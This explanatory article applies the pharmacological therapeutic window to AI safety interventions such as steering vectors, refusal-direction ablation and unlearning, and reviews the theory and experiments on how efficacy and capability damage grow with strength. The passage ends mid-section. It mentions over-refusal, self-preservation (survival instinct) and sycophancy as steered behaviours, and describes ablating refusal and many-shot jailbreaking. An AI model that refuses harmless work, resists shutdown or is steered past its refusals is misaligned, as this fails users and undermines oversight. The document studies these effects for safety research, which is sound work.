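# Therapeutic windows for AI safety interventions: how intended effect and capability damage grow with strength

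## What is a therapeutic window?

A therapeutic window is the range of doses high enough for a drug to have its intended effect but low enough to avoid unacceptable harm. Most drugs have a wide window, but a few common ones have a window so narrow that doctors measure the drug in the patient's blood and change the dose in very small steps. *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives two examples: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine.

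A similar problem comes up with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have several ways of changing a trained model to make it safer. They can push its internal state toward honesty, strengthen its tendency to decline dangerous requests, or train it until it can no longer answer questions about making pathogens. Many of these interventions have an adjustable strength. At higher strengths the intended effect grows, but the model may also lose knowledge, write less fluently or start declining harmless requests. For any given intervention, it is an open question whether some strength has a useful effect without doing too much damage. Pharmacologists have asked the same question about drugs for more than a century, and they have identified several mistakes that lead to misleading answers.

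### Graded and quantal curves

A dose-response curve plots dose on the horizontal axis and response on the vertical axis. Pharmacology2000's *General Principles* distinguishes two kinds. A graded curve shows the size of an effect in one individual at each dose, such as how far 5 mg or 10 mg lowers a particular patient's blood pressure. A quantal curve shows how often an all-or-none response occurs in a population, such as the share of patients whose headache goes away at each dose. To draw a quantal curve, someone must first decide what counts as a response.

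Quantal curves slope because individuals differ. In *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, Trevan (1927) showed this with several poisons, including cocaine injected into mice. A dose of 0.3 mg per 20 grams of mouse killed none of 20 animals, 0.4 mg killed about 16%, and 0.8 mg killed all 20. Each mouse has its own lethal dose, and the height of the curve at a given dose is the share of mice whose lethal dose is at or below it. If all mice were identical, the curve would be a vertical line, so its steepness measures how alike the subjects are. For cocaine in mice, the dose that killed every animal was about 3.85 times the dose that killed only an occasional one, compared with about 20 times for dysentery toxin.

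Trevan's paper also introduced the median lethal dose, or LD50, to replace the "minimal lethal dose", which different authors had used to mean anything from a dose that kills an occasional animal to one that kills them all. The older practice of dividing a drug's poisonous dose by its curative dose goes back to the German physician Paul Ehrlich, who called the result the chemotherapeutic index.

Pharmacologists now use three medians of this kind:

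- The ED50 is the dose that produces the intended effect in half of subjects.
- The TD50 is the dose that produces a stated toxic effect in half of subjects.
- The LD50 is the dose that kills half of them.

(On a graded curve the same symbol, ED50, means something else: the dose that produces half of the drug's maximum effect.)

All of these numbers depend on the chosen endpoint. *Therapeutic index, ED50, TD50 and LD50*, a set of study notes for intensive-care trainees from Deranged Physiology, uses the example of an antibiotic. The drug might count as working when bacterial growth slows, when the blood is clear of bacteria, or when the patient recovers, and each choice gives a different ED50. A drug also has a different TD50 for each side effect. The ED50 is of little use for an anaesthetic, since that dose puts only half of patients to sleep, so anaesthetists may prefer the ED95, the dose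 that works in 95% of patients.

### The Hill equation

The usual formula for both kinds of curve comes from the British physiologist Archibald Hill, who published it in 1910:

$$E = \frac{d^n}{ED50^n + d^n}$$

Here *d* is the dose and *E* is the response, on a scale from 0 to 1. The response is zero at a dose of zero, one half at the ED50, and approaches 1 at very large doses. The exponent *n*, which pharmacologists call the Hill coefficient or the slope, sets how steeply the curve rises. Raising the response from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in dose when *n* = 1, but only a threefold increase when *n* = 4.

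On a graded curve, *E* is the fraction of the maximum effect. On a quantal curve, it is the probability that a randomly chosen subject responds, so the equation is treated as a probability distribution over individual thresholds. *Novel in vitro and mathematical models for the prediction of chemical toxicity* cites a model by Rougier and colleagues that uses the equation this way to calculate the chance that an aminoglycoside antibiotic damages a patient's kidneys. The same equation describes toxicity, with the TD50 in place of the ED50 and a separate slope.

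For a given drug and effect, the two parameters are fixed. *Optimal design of dose and drug pharmacokinetic characteristics* describes them as intrinsic to the way the drug binds its target, so a doctor who changes the dose moves along the curve without changing its shape. The equation in this form also assumes that the response eventually reaches 100%, which is not always true. For example, a drug that never works in more than 60% of patients has no ED95. Merck Manuals' *Dose-Response Relationships* compares drugs that differ in potency (how little of the drug gives a particular effect) and in maximum effect, and a more potent drug can have a lower maximum effect.

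Rearranging the equation gives the dose at which a share *p* of subjects respond:

$$d_p = ED50 \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/n}$$

This is the only other formula that the comparison of benefit and harm requires.

### The therapeutic index

The therapeutic index is the TD50 divided by the ED50. A drug that works in half of patients at 20 mg and harms half of them at 200 mg has an index of 10. A larger index means, roughly, a safer drug. But the definition varies. Animal studies often use the LD50 in place of the TD50. Merck Manuals divides the minimum toxic concentration by the median effective one. Drug developers usually work with exposure, the amount of drug that reaches the blood, and divide the highest exposure that causes no toxicity by the exposure that gives the desired effect. Two published indices are comparable only if they use the same definition and endpoints.

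According to Holt (2023), in *Therapeutic index*, most drugs have an index of 100 or higher, but several commonly used ones are below 10. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* reports that doctors can give drugs with an index above 10 to most patients without trouble, and that researchers have set the cutoff for a "narrow" index at 2 or at 3. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, report that US rules count a drug as narrow when its LD50 is less than twice its ED50. They also report that, for narrow-index drugs, the European Medicines Agency requires a generic version's overall exposure to fall within 90.00–111.11% of the original's, instead of the usual 80.00–125.00%.

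When the index is close to or below 1, the doses that help overlap with the doses that harm. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* concludes that, for one class of cancer drugs, benefit must be separated from harm by something other than raising the dose, such as delivering the drug selectively to the tumour. Doctors have sometimes used drugs with such a low index anyway. In the early twentieth century they treated sleeping sickness in Africa with atoxyl, whose curative dose was almost the same as the largest dose patients could survive. According to *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940*, atoxyl caused partial or total blindness in up to 20% of patients, yet it stayed in use because it was cheap, easy to inject and stable in tropical heat. How much harm is acceptable depends on the disease and the alternatives, which a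 dose-response curve does not show.

The therapeutic window makes this judgement explicit. Deranged Physiology quotes a textbook definition, the range between the minimum therapeutic dose and the minimum toxic dose, and criticises it for leaving "minimum" undefined. The minimum toxic dose could be the dose that is toxic to one patient in a hundred or to one in ten. A usable definition specifies two numbers, the smallest share of subjects in whom the drug must work and the largest share it may harm. The window is then the set of doses that meet both conditions, which may be empty.

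### Why the same index can mean different risks

The index uses only the midpoints of the two curves, so it does not reflect their slopes. In biology, the curves for benefit and harm need not be parallel, though textbooks tend to draw them that way.

Suppose two imaginary drugs both have an ED50 of 1 and an efficacy slope of 4, so at any given dose, they work equally well. Both also have a TD50 of 4, so both have an index of 4. They differ only in the slope of toxicity, which is 4 for the "steep" drug and 1 for the "shallow" drug.

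Suppose a doctor wants the drug to work in 95% of patients. By the formula above, the dose is (0.95/0.05)^(1/4), the fourth root of 19, or about 2.09. For the steep drug the share harmed at that dose is 2.09⁴/(4⁴ + 2.09⁴), about 7%. For the shallow drug it is 2.09/(4 + 2.09), about 34%. Other doses give the following:

| Dose | Share in whom it works | Share harmed, steep drug | Share harmed, shallow drug |
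| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 (ED50) | 50% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1.41 | 80% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 2.09 | 95% | 7% | 34% |
| 3.15 | 99% | 28% | 44% |
| 4.00 (TD50) | 99.6% | 50% | 50% |

The shallow drug harms a fifth of patients at a dose that helps only half. Above the TD50, the steep drug becomes the more harmful one, harming 94% of patients at a dose of 8 compared with the shallow drug's 67%, but a sensible doctor would not prescribe doses that high.

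In this example, a dose is within the window if it works in at least 95% of patients and harms at most 10%. The steep drug has a narrow window, from 2.09 to 2.31. The shallow drug reaches the 10% limit for harm at a dose of 0.44, where it works in fewer than 4% of patients, so it has no window.

The general condition follows from applying the formula for *d_p* to each curve. Let *p* be the share in whom the drug must work, *q* the share it may harm, *n* the efficacy slope and *m* the toxicity slope. A window exists when

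$$\frac{TD50}{ED50} \ge \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/n} \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/m}$$

With *p* at 95% and *q* at 10%, the right-hand side is about 3.6 for the steep drug and about 19 for the shallow one. An index of 4 is therefore just enough for the steep drug but far too small for the shallow one. Judging whether an index is large enough requires knowing both slopes and both standards.

For this reason, toxicologists often use a stricter ratio, TD1/ED99, which is the dose that harms 1% of subjects divided by the dose that works in 99%. UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* calls this the margin of safety. If it is at least 1, some dose works in at least 99% of subjects and harms at most 1%. The steep drug's ratio is 0.40 and the shallow drug's is about 0.013, so neither meets this standard. To reach 1 with the same slopes, the steep drug would need a therapeutic index of about 10 and the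 shallow drug one of about 310.

The stricter ratio has its own drawbacks. As Deranged Physiology points out, there may be no dose at which a drug works in 99% of patients, and a mild side effect in 1% of patients may not matter. The tails of a curve are also hard to measure. Trevan favoured the median partly because an experimenter can find it without mapping the whole curve, but even the median takes many animals to estimate. When a dose kills half of all mice on average, the observed death rate in a group of 30 can fall anywhere from about 23% to 77%. With 100 subjects, an estimate of the TD1 depends on the response of a single subject.

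### From patients to prompts

Researchers can apply these ideas to a language model by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of activations, typically thousands of them. The model computes the activations afresh for each text, whereas its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Researchers with access to the model's internals can read and overwrite the activations while it runs.

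A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations at a chosen layer. The steered activations are *h* + α*v*, where *h* is the activations of one token, *v* is the vector, and the coefficient α sets the strength. One common way to find *v* is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in some trait, such as honest and dishonest answers, average the activations over each set, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. The result points from dishonest toward honest text, provided the two sets differ in nothing else. A negative coefficient pushes the opposite way. Steering does not change the weights, so the effect ends when researchers stop adding the vector.

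A chatbot refuses when it declines a request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. A refusal direction is a direction in the model's activations that affects whether it refuses. Researchers can find one by the same kind of subtraction, using harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Removal, or ablation, means taking away the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If *r* is a unit vector in that direction, the activations *h* become *h* − λ(*r*·*h*)*r*, where λ = 1 removes that part completely and λ = 0.5 removes half of it.

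Unlearning changes the model's weights. A developer picks a forget set, such as texts on how to grow dangerous viruses, and a retain set, such as ordinary biology and general prose. The developer then trains the model further to do worse on the forget set while performing about as well as before on the retain set. Strength can be measured by the number of training steps or by how much the training emphasizes forgetting relative to retaining. Unlike steering, unlearning permanently alters the model, although the knowledge may not be gone for good.

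A capability benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. One of the most common, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Leading models now score so high that MMLU barely distinguishes between them, but it can still reveal damage. If a model scores 80% before an intervention and 72% after it, the model now gets wrong at least a tenth of the questions it used to get right.

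In pharmacological terms, the dose is the strength of the intervention, and the subjects are prompts or test items. Efficacy is the change in the behaviour or knowledge that the intervention targets. Toxicity is off-target damage, meaning any unwanted change outside that behaviour or knowledge.

| Intervention | Dose | Efficacy | Off-target damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering toward honesty | Coefficient α | More honest answers | Lost knowledge, poorer reasoning, garbled text |
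| Strengthening refusal | Coefficient on the refusal direction | More harmful requests declined | Harmless requests declined (over-refusal), lost knowledge |
| Weakening refusal, to cure over-refusal | Share λ of the direction removed | Fewer harmless requests declined | Harmful requests answered |
| Unlearning | Training steps | Fewer correct answers on the forget set | Fewer correct answers on everything else |

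Both kinds of curve also apply to AI interventions. For one prompt, the probability that the model declines it at each strength gives a graded curve. For 200 prompts, the share that the model declines at each strength gives a quantal curve. As with Trevan's mice, the slope of the quantal curve depends on how alike the prompts are. It is steep if the model switches from answering to refusing at nearly the same coefficient for every prompt, and shallow if that coefficient varies widely.

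Trevan could not directly determine the lethal dose for an individual animal, because repeated doses build up in the body and an animal's tolerance may change from day to day. Steering experiments avoid this problem because the model starts every run from the same state. A researcher can test one prompt at twenty different strengths and see where the answer changes, and can do something similar for unlearning by saving copies of the model during training. The analogy with drugs is weaker in other ways. A steering coefficient of 5 has no fixed meaning across models or layers, whereas 5 mg is the same amount for every patient. A drug can also cure and harm the same patient, but the prompts that show efficacy are usually not the items that show damage.

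The window for a model needs the same two standards as the window for a drug. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to decline at least 95% of a set of harmful requests. The lowest intervention strength that achieves this is the lower edge of the window. The upper edge depends on how much damage the developer will tolerate, including a capability budget, which is the largest acceptable loss on chosen capability tests. Suppose the budget is two percentage points on MMLU, and the developer also wants the chatbot to decline no more than 5% of harmless requests. Each limit sets a maximum strength, and the lower of the two is the upper edge. Adding a limit on another kind of damage can narrow or close the window but can't widen it, so a window that looks wide on MMLU alone may shrink or disappear when the developer tests for other damage.

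## Why would a safety intervention have a window at all?

A steering vector shifts the activations at its layer whatever the prompt is about, so a vector that makes a model decline to explain bomb-making also affects its answer to a question about contract law. In two theoretical accounts of steering, the benefit at first grows in proportion to the dose, while the damage grows with its square. Halving a small dose then halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter. If the damage also grew in proportion to the dose, small doses would have the same ratio of benefit to damage as large ones.

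### From a push to a probability

A language model ends its computation by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the probability that each token comes next. Suppose steering adds 1 to the score of "No" and leaves the score of "Yes" unchanged. This multiplies the odds of "No" against "Yes" by about 2.72, and adding another 1 multiplies them by 2.72 again. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in a straight line with steering strength. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is steepest near 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

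The Hill equation also produces an S-shaped curve, but its log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of the dose. The difference matters near zero, because a drug has no effect at zero dose, whereas an unsteered model already has some tendency to refuse, which a negative coefficient can reduce.

### A floor under good behaviour

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, turned this reasoning into a guarantee. They count every possible answer to a prompt as either aligned or misaligned. The behaviour score *B* is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so *B* = −0.5 means that 25% of answers are aligned, and *B* = 0.9 means that 95% are. Their first theorem puts a floor under this score:

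$$B \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

- *r* is the dose, the coefficient on a set of steering vectors that all have length 1.
- *B*₀ is the behaviour score without steering.
- λ is the distance that the activations in the model's last layer move per unit of dose.
- Δ is the margin, the smallest amount by which a unit of that movement favours any aligned answer over any misaligned one.

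The function tanh is a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. Because arctanh is its inverse, the curve starts at *B*₀ when the dose is zero.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the last layer moves in proportion to the dose, which can hold only for fairly small doses. The second is linear separability, which means that the push raises the score of every aligned answer by more than it raises the score of any misaligned answer. This is a demanding condition for a vector built from a hundred or so pairs of example texts. Wolf and colleagues also prove a weaker version in which a few misaligned answers violate this condition. The floor is then slightly lower and holds only up to a maximum dose, because a large enough push would make those few answers dominate.

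The "linear gain" also depends on where the model starts. The floor's slope at zero dose is Δλ(1 − *B*₀²), which is 0.75Δλ for a model that starts at −0.5 but only 0.02Δλ for one that starts at −0.99. The first doses therefore have almost no effect on a model that almost never gives the desired answer.

### Noise on everything else

For questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds a random amount, positive or negative, to the score of each likely answer, without systematically favouring right answers over wrong ones.

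A small example shows why such noise does little harm at first. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. Steering adds *x* to the score of one wrong answer and subtracts *x* from the other. With *x* = 0.5, the right answer falls to 78.0%, and with *x* = 1 it falls to 72.2%. Doubling *x* roughly quadruples the loss, from 2.0 points to 7.8, because when *x* is small the effects of the two changes almost cancel, and what remains grows with the square of *x*.

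The second theorem puts a ceiling on *P*, the probability of a correct answer:

$$P \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,c\,\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2\beta^2 r^2\right)}$$

*P*₀ is the probability without steering, and λ and *r* are as before. σ is the standard deviation of the noise per unit of movement, and β depends on how the noise happens to fall on a particular question's wrong answers. The constant *c* lies between 0 and 1 and allows for slack in the proof.

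The ceiling holds with probability 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of answers that carry most of the probability, so for a four-option question it holds half the time. In the other cases, the right answer receives the largest or the smallest push, and its probability approaches 1 or 0 at high doses. Averaged over many questions with *N* options, accuracy falls to 1/*N*, the score of random guessing.

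The noise assumption is reasonable for contract law, but much less so for a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as how to kill the weeds in a lawn. A push toward refusal probably also makes the model more likely to refuse that request, in proportion to the dose. The argument that small doses do little damage may therefore fail for over-refusal, the kind of damage closest to the intended effect.

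### One window and one empty window

An imaginary case shows what the two bounds imply together. To keep it simple, set *c* to 1, so that the damage curve starts at *P*₀, and write *k* for ½λ²σ²β²:

$$P = \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1 + k r^2)}$$

Suppose the unsteered model has a behaviour score of −0.5, Δλ is 1, and the developer wants a score of 0.9. The dose that guarantees this is arctanh(0.9) − arctanh(−0.5), which is 1.47 + 0.55, or about 2.02. Suppose also that the model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and the developer will accept a loss of five points. Accuracy falls to 75% when *kr*² is one third. If *k* is 0.05, that dose is about 2.58, so the window runs from 2.02 to 2.58. If *k* is 0.5, it is about 0.82, which is below 2.02, so there is no window.

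| Dose *r* | Aligned answers | Correct answers, *k* = 0.05 | Correct answers, *k* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| 0.82 | 63% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| 1.00 | 71% | 79.2% | 72.7% |
| 2.02 | 95% | 76.9% | 56.8% |
| 2.58 | 98% | 75.0% | 48.0% |

Alignment improves linearly with dose while accuracy loss grows quadratically, so a small dose does little damage relative to its benefit. A dose of 0.5 nearly doubles the share of aligned answers, to 48%, and lowers accuracy by two points even in the more fragile model. But a model that behaves well only 48% of the time is not safe. Raising the share to 95% takes four times the dose, which increases the fragile model's accuracy loss from 2 points to 23.

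For a target *B*\* and a budget *b*, a window exists when the effective dose is no larger than the tolerable one:

$$\frac{\operatorname{arctanh} B^{*} - \operatorname{arctanh} B_0}{\Delta\lambda} \le \sqrt{\frac{b}{k\,(P_0-b)(1-P_0)}}$$

With the numbers above, this requires *k* to be at most about 0.082. But if the model began at −0.99 instead of −0.5, the effective dose would be 4.12 and the window would be empty even with *k* at 0.05.

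λ appears on both sides, since *k* contains λ². If λ is about the same for both kinds of prompt, it cancels, and the condition depends on the ratio Δ/(σβ), which must be at least 2.5 in the example. Rescaling the vector therefore doesn't help, because it changes only the numerical strength setting. A direction helps if it separates good answers from bad ones by a wide margin and disturbs unrelated answers little.

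These are bounds, not predictions. The first is a floor, so a real model may reach the target at a dose well below 2.02, and a usable dose may exist even when *k* = 0.5. The second is a ceiling, so a real model may exhaust its budget well before 2.58, and a usable dose may not exist even when *k* = 0.05. Setting *c* to 1 also makes the ceiling stricter than the one in the theorem.

The paper is also inconsistent about its first theorem, which is printed with Δλ although the proof ends with Δλ/2. With Δλ/2, the effective dose in the example doubles to 4.04, and there is no window for either value of *k*.

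### How well the bounds fit

Wolf and colleagues tested both curves on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They steered the raw pretrained version toward harmlessness and away from racism, and steered the chat version in the opposite directions. They measured behaviour with 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, and helpfulness with 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects. Behaviour followed a tanh-like curve. The probability of a correct MMLU answer peaked near zero dose and fell roughly as a parabola, as did the chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. By a dose of 2.5 every behaviour score had changed sign, which means only that more than half of the answers had switched. They judged the loss of helpfulness at that dose to be modest.

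They checked the noise assumption directly on the ten most likely answers to each knowledge question. Steering changed the answers' scores relative to the correct one. These changes were approximately normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to the dose. This is good evidence for the mechanism behind the quadratic loss, at least for these questions and vectors.

The parameter values are much less certain. Fitting the behaviour curves gave a Δλ of 0.5 to 3, whereas estimating it from the model's last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gap to the last-layer method, which requires one margin to hold over the whole range of doses. Replacing Δλ with Δλ/2 in the fitted formula would double the gap. For λσβ, the ranges overlap, with 0.33 to 0.66 from fitting and 0.1 to 0.4 from the last layer.

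The fitted range for λσβ corresponds to a *k* between about 0.05 and 0.22, so the fragile model in the example is worse than any that was measured. But the fitted range for Δλ moves the effective dose from 4.04 down to 0.67, while the tolerable dose lies between about 1.2 and 2.5. There is no window for any fitted value of *k* when the effective dose is 4.04, and there is one for every fitted value when it is 0.67. The theory explains why a window is possible, but measurement is needed to tell whether a particular model has one.

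### Similar curves from a trained model

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, start from different assumptions. In their simplified setting, the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, such as lower-case letters and capitals. Each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a prompt from its own concept than after any other. The language model has learned these probabilities perfectly and turns its activations into logits in a single step. They build the steering vector in the usual way, from positive prompts that express the target concept and negative prompts that don't. They acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

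With these simplifications, steering with coefficient α multiplies the probability of each token *z* by *e*^(α*M*(*z*)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *M*(*z*) is a log-odds that compares how likely the token is after the positive prompts with how likely it is after the negative ones. It is positive only for tokens that belong to the target concept.

Take three imaginary words. "Ecstatic" has an *M* of 3, "happy" has 2 and "chair" has −1, and steering is toward joy:

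| Coefficient α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "chair" | Both joy words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 93% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The last column follows a sigmoid, as their theorem on concepts predicts. Their theorem on single tokens covers the other columns. The probability of the token with the highest *M* rises throughout, that of the token with the lowest *M* falls throughout, and that of every other token rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens in the target concept peak at higher coefficients than tokens outside it. Between coefficients of 2 and 4, the share of joyful words hardly changes, but "ecstatic" replaces "happy" and the output loses its variety. Measuring efficacy alone would show almost no difference between those two coefficients.

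Their third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and it is the quantity that training minimises. Near zero, steering raises it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\operatorname{Var}(M)}\,\alpha^2$$

where the bar stands for an average over prompts, and the variance is taken over the tokens likely to follow each one. The absence of a linear term has a simple cause. A perfectly trained model sits at the bottom of its loss curve, and a smooth curve is flat at its bottom. The coefficient closely resembles the one in Wolf and colleagues' ceiling. In both formulas, the damage depends on how unequally the push treats the plausible answers, and a vector that raised all of their scores equally would cost nothing.

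The flat-bottom argument applies to the training loss. A benchmark score may not be at its peak before steering, so small doses could lower it, or even raise it, in proportion to their size.

For extreme strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues drop the simplified model and prove a result for a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before it computes the logits. Once α*v* is far larger than everything else in the activations, rescaling leaves only the direction of *v*, and the model gives the same next-token distribution for every prompt. Damage therefore levels off at high strengths.

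This result also limits when Wolf and colleagues' floor applies. Their curve approaches 1 because they assume the last layer keeps moving in proportion to the dose. If the logits settle at fixed values instead, the behaviour score settles too, but not necessarily near 1.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. To test whether a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge them.

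In all of the models, cross-entropy was lowest near zero steering strength, rose in both directions, and levelled off at large strengths. MMLU scores also fell as steering toward "evil" grew stronger. The probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, as predicted. The predicted sigmoid was less consistent but still held more often than not. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less regular than the other models, and a difficult concept such as lying gave messier results than joy. In some runs, the most likely next token over a range of strengths was a dash or a full stop, so the concept faded from the text in that range.

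One deviation came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward "evil" produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil, and a more precise instruction to the judge removed most of it. By design, the judge also counted any text with a word related to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A concept curve near 100% may therefore reflect gibberish, and it doesn't show whether the dose is tolerable.

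From these results, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule for choosing the strength. The first step is to find the largest coefficient that can be used before the model clearly degenerates, for example by putting nearly all of its probability on a few tokens or by ignoring the prompt. The second is to search below that coefficient for the one at which the target concept appears most, subject to a limit such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. The rule always returns the best coefficient within the limit, even if it misses the safety target, so a safety intervention also needs a check that this coefficient reaches the target. In the example with *k* = 0.5, the rule would choose a dose of 0.82, at which the floor guarantees only 63% aligned answers.

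### Straight lines, flips and collapse

Researchers report different shapes for these curves, from straight lines to sudden jumps. Much of the disagreement comes from testing different ranges of intervention strength.

The most linear dose-response relationships come from small doses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models toward each of five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and recorded their answers to a psychological questionnaire. They measured the dose as the size of the push relative to the activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers changed approximately linearly with the dose, and capability held up at relative doses of up to 0.20. These results are compatible with a sigmoid, since any short stretch of one looks straight. The linearity is also partly due to selection, because they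 chose the layer to steer in each model by how well it responded to the dose.

The models responded differently to the same relative dose. Questionnaire scores moved about 20 times as far per unit of dose in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B as in the base version. In Alibaba's Qwen models, instruction tuning instead reduced the response by a factor of two to four.

Over a wider range of strengths, the S-shaped curve becomes visible. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives this curve independently, by treating steering as a change in the model's belief, before it reads the prompt, that it should act out a certain persona. Steering adds an amount proportional to its strength to the log-odds of that belief, and examples in the prompt add an amount that grows with their number. The paper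 fits this equation to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions about personas such as "psychopathy". The equation's predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The fit breaks down at strengths outside −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others.

Because the two terms add, the dose needed to suppress a behaviour depends on how strongly the prompt encourages it. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with dozens of examples of the model misbehaving. A lower edge measured on short prompts would be too low for this attack.

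In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested higher doses on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities of matched pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The log-odds of the first against the second rose linearly at small doses, then bent, then flattened. A separate measure of whether the model could still produce a valid answer of either kind peaked near zero dose and fell as the dose moved away from zero in either direction. They found the same shapes when they scaled up changes to the model's weights instead of a steering vector, so the pattern is not unique to steering.

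Their explanation is that training teaches a model to interpret only a limited region of activations, and a large push moves its activations outside that region. Equations built on this idea fitted most of the curves with an *R*² above 0.95. But the equation for the concept has nine adjustable numbers and could fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Unlike the simpler theories, this explanation allows for the possibility that too high a dose reduces the intended effect as well as the model's abilities.

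Curves for single prompts can be far more abrupt. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models of up to 3 billion parameters at five strengths between 0.005 and 0.05. In one test, GPT-2 continued an aggressive text while being steered toward calm. When the strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the probability of anger in the output, as measured by an independent classifier, fell from 0.945 to 0.041. Jeong describes three landmarks on such a curve: a flip point where the behaviour changes, a sweet spot where the effect is strong and the text still reads well, and a collapse point where the text breaks down.

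If prompts behave like Trevan's mice, each should flip suddenly at its own dose, while the average over many should change gradually. Wolf and colleagues saw both in the same experiment. They had the model always choose its most likely next token, so its response to each harmful instruction flipped at a single dose. The flip points were spread evenly, and the average over 100 instructions was close to a straight line. Jeong's flip point is thus the threshold for one prompt, and a developer who set the dose there would leave every prompt with a higher threshold unprotected.

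Past the sweet spot, the models failed in different ways. Jeong measured the output's perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well, and compared it at the highest and lowest strengths. In Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose 125-fold in the base version and 44-fold in the instruction-tuned one, as the text became incoherent. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell to between 0.3 and 0.6 times its starting value because the model kept repeating words such as "contentment", which is easy to predict. This repetition resembles what Taimeskhanov and colleagues expect at extreme strength, which is output that no longer depends on the prompt. Perplexity alone cannot detect this kind of collapse, because it fell even further in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, to 0.2 times its starting value, and Jeong classed that model's output as coherent.

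## How is a window measured?

To measure a window, researchers apply an intervention at a series of strengths and record the effect and the damage at each one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours in four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The behaviours were sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), refusal, hallucination (making up facts), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct (favouring the model's own continued operation), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and coordination with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, which gives 56 cases.

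### Finding the vector and the layer

Raj built each steering vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), the usual subtraction of average activations. Each pair of activations came from two answers to the same question, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The sycophancy vector came from 900 such pairs and the corrigibility vector from 204. Raj kept a second group of questions for choosing the settings and a third for the final test.

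The model chooses between two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Efficacy is the change in the probability the model assigns to that answer. If steering raises the probability from 40% to 55%, efficacy is 15 percentage points.

These models have 28 or 32 layers, and steering works much better at some than at others. Raj first tried coefficients of −1 and +1 at every layer and found the one where the two results differed most. He then tested nine layers around it, using coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and chose the layer with the largest total effect in the two directions. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama models and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

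Raj chose the layer before looking at capability. Intervening at a neighbouring layer might have had a slightly weaker effect and done much less damage, but this procedure would have missed it. An empty window at the chosen layer therefore doesn't mean that the model has no window at any other layer.

### The relative dose

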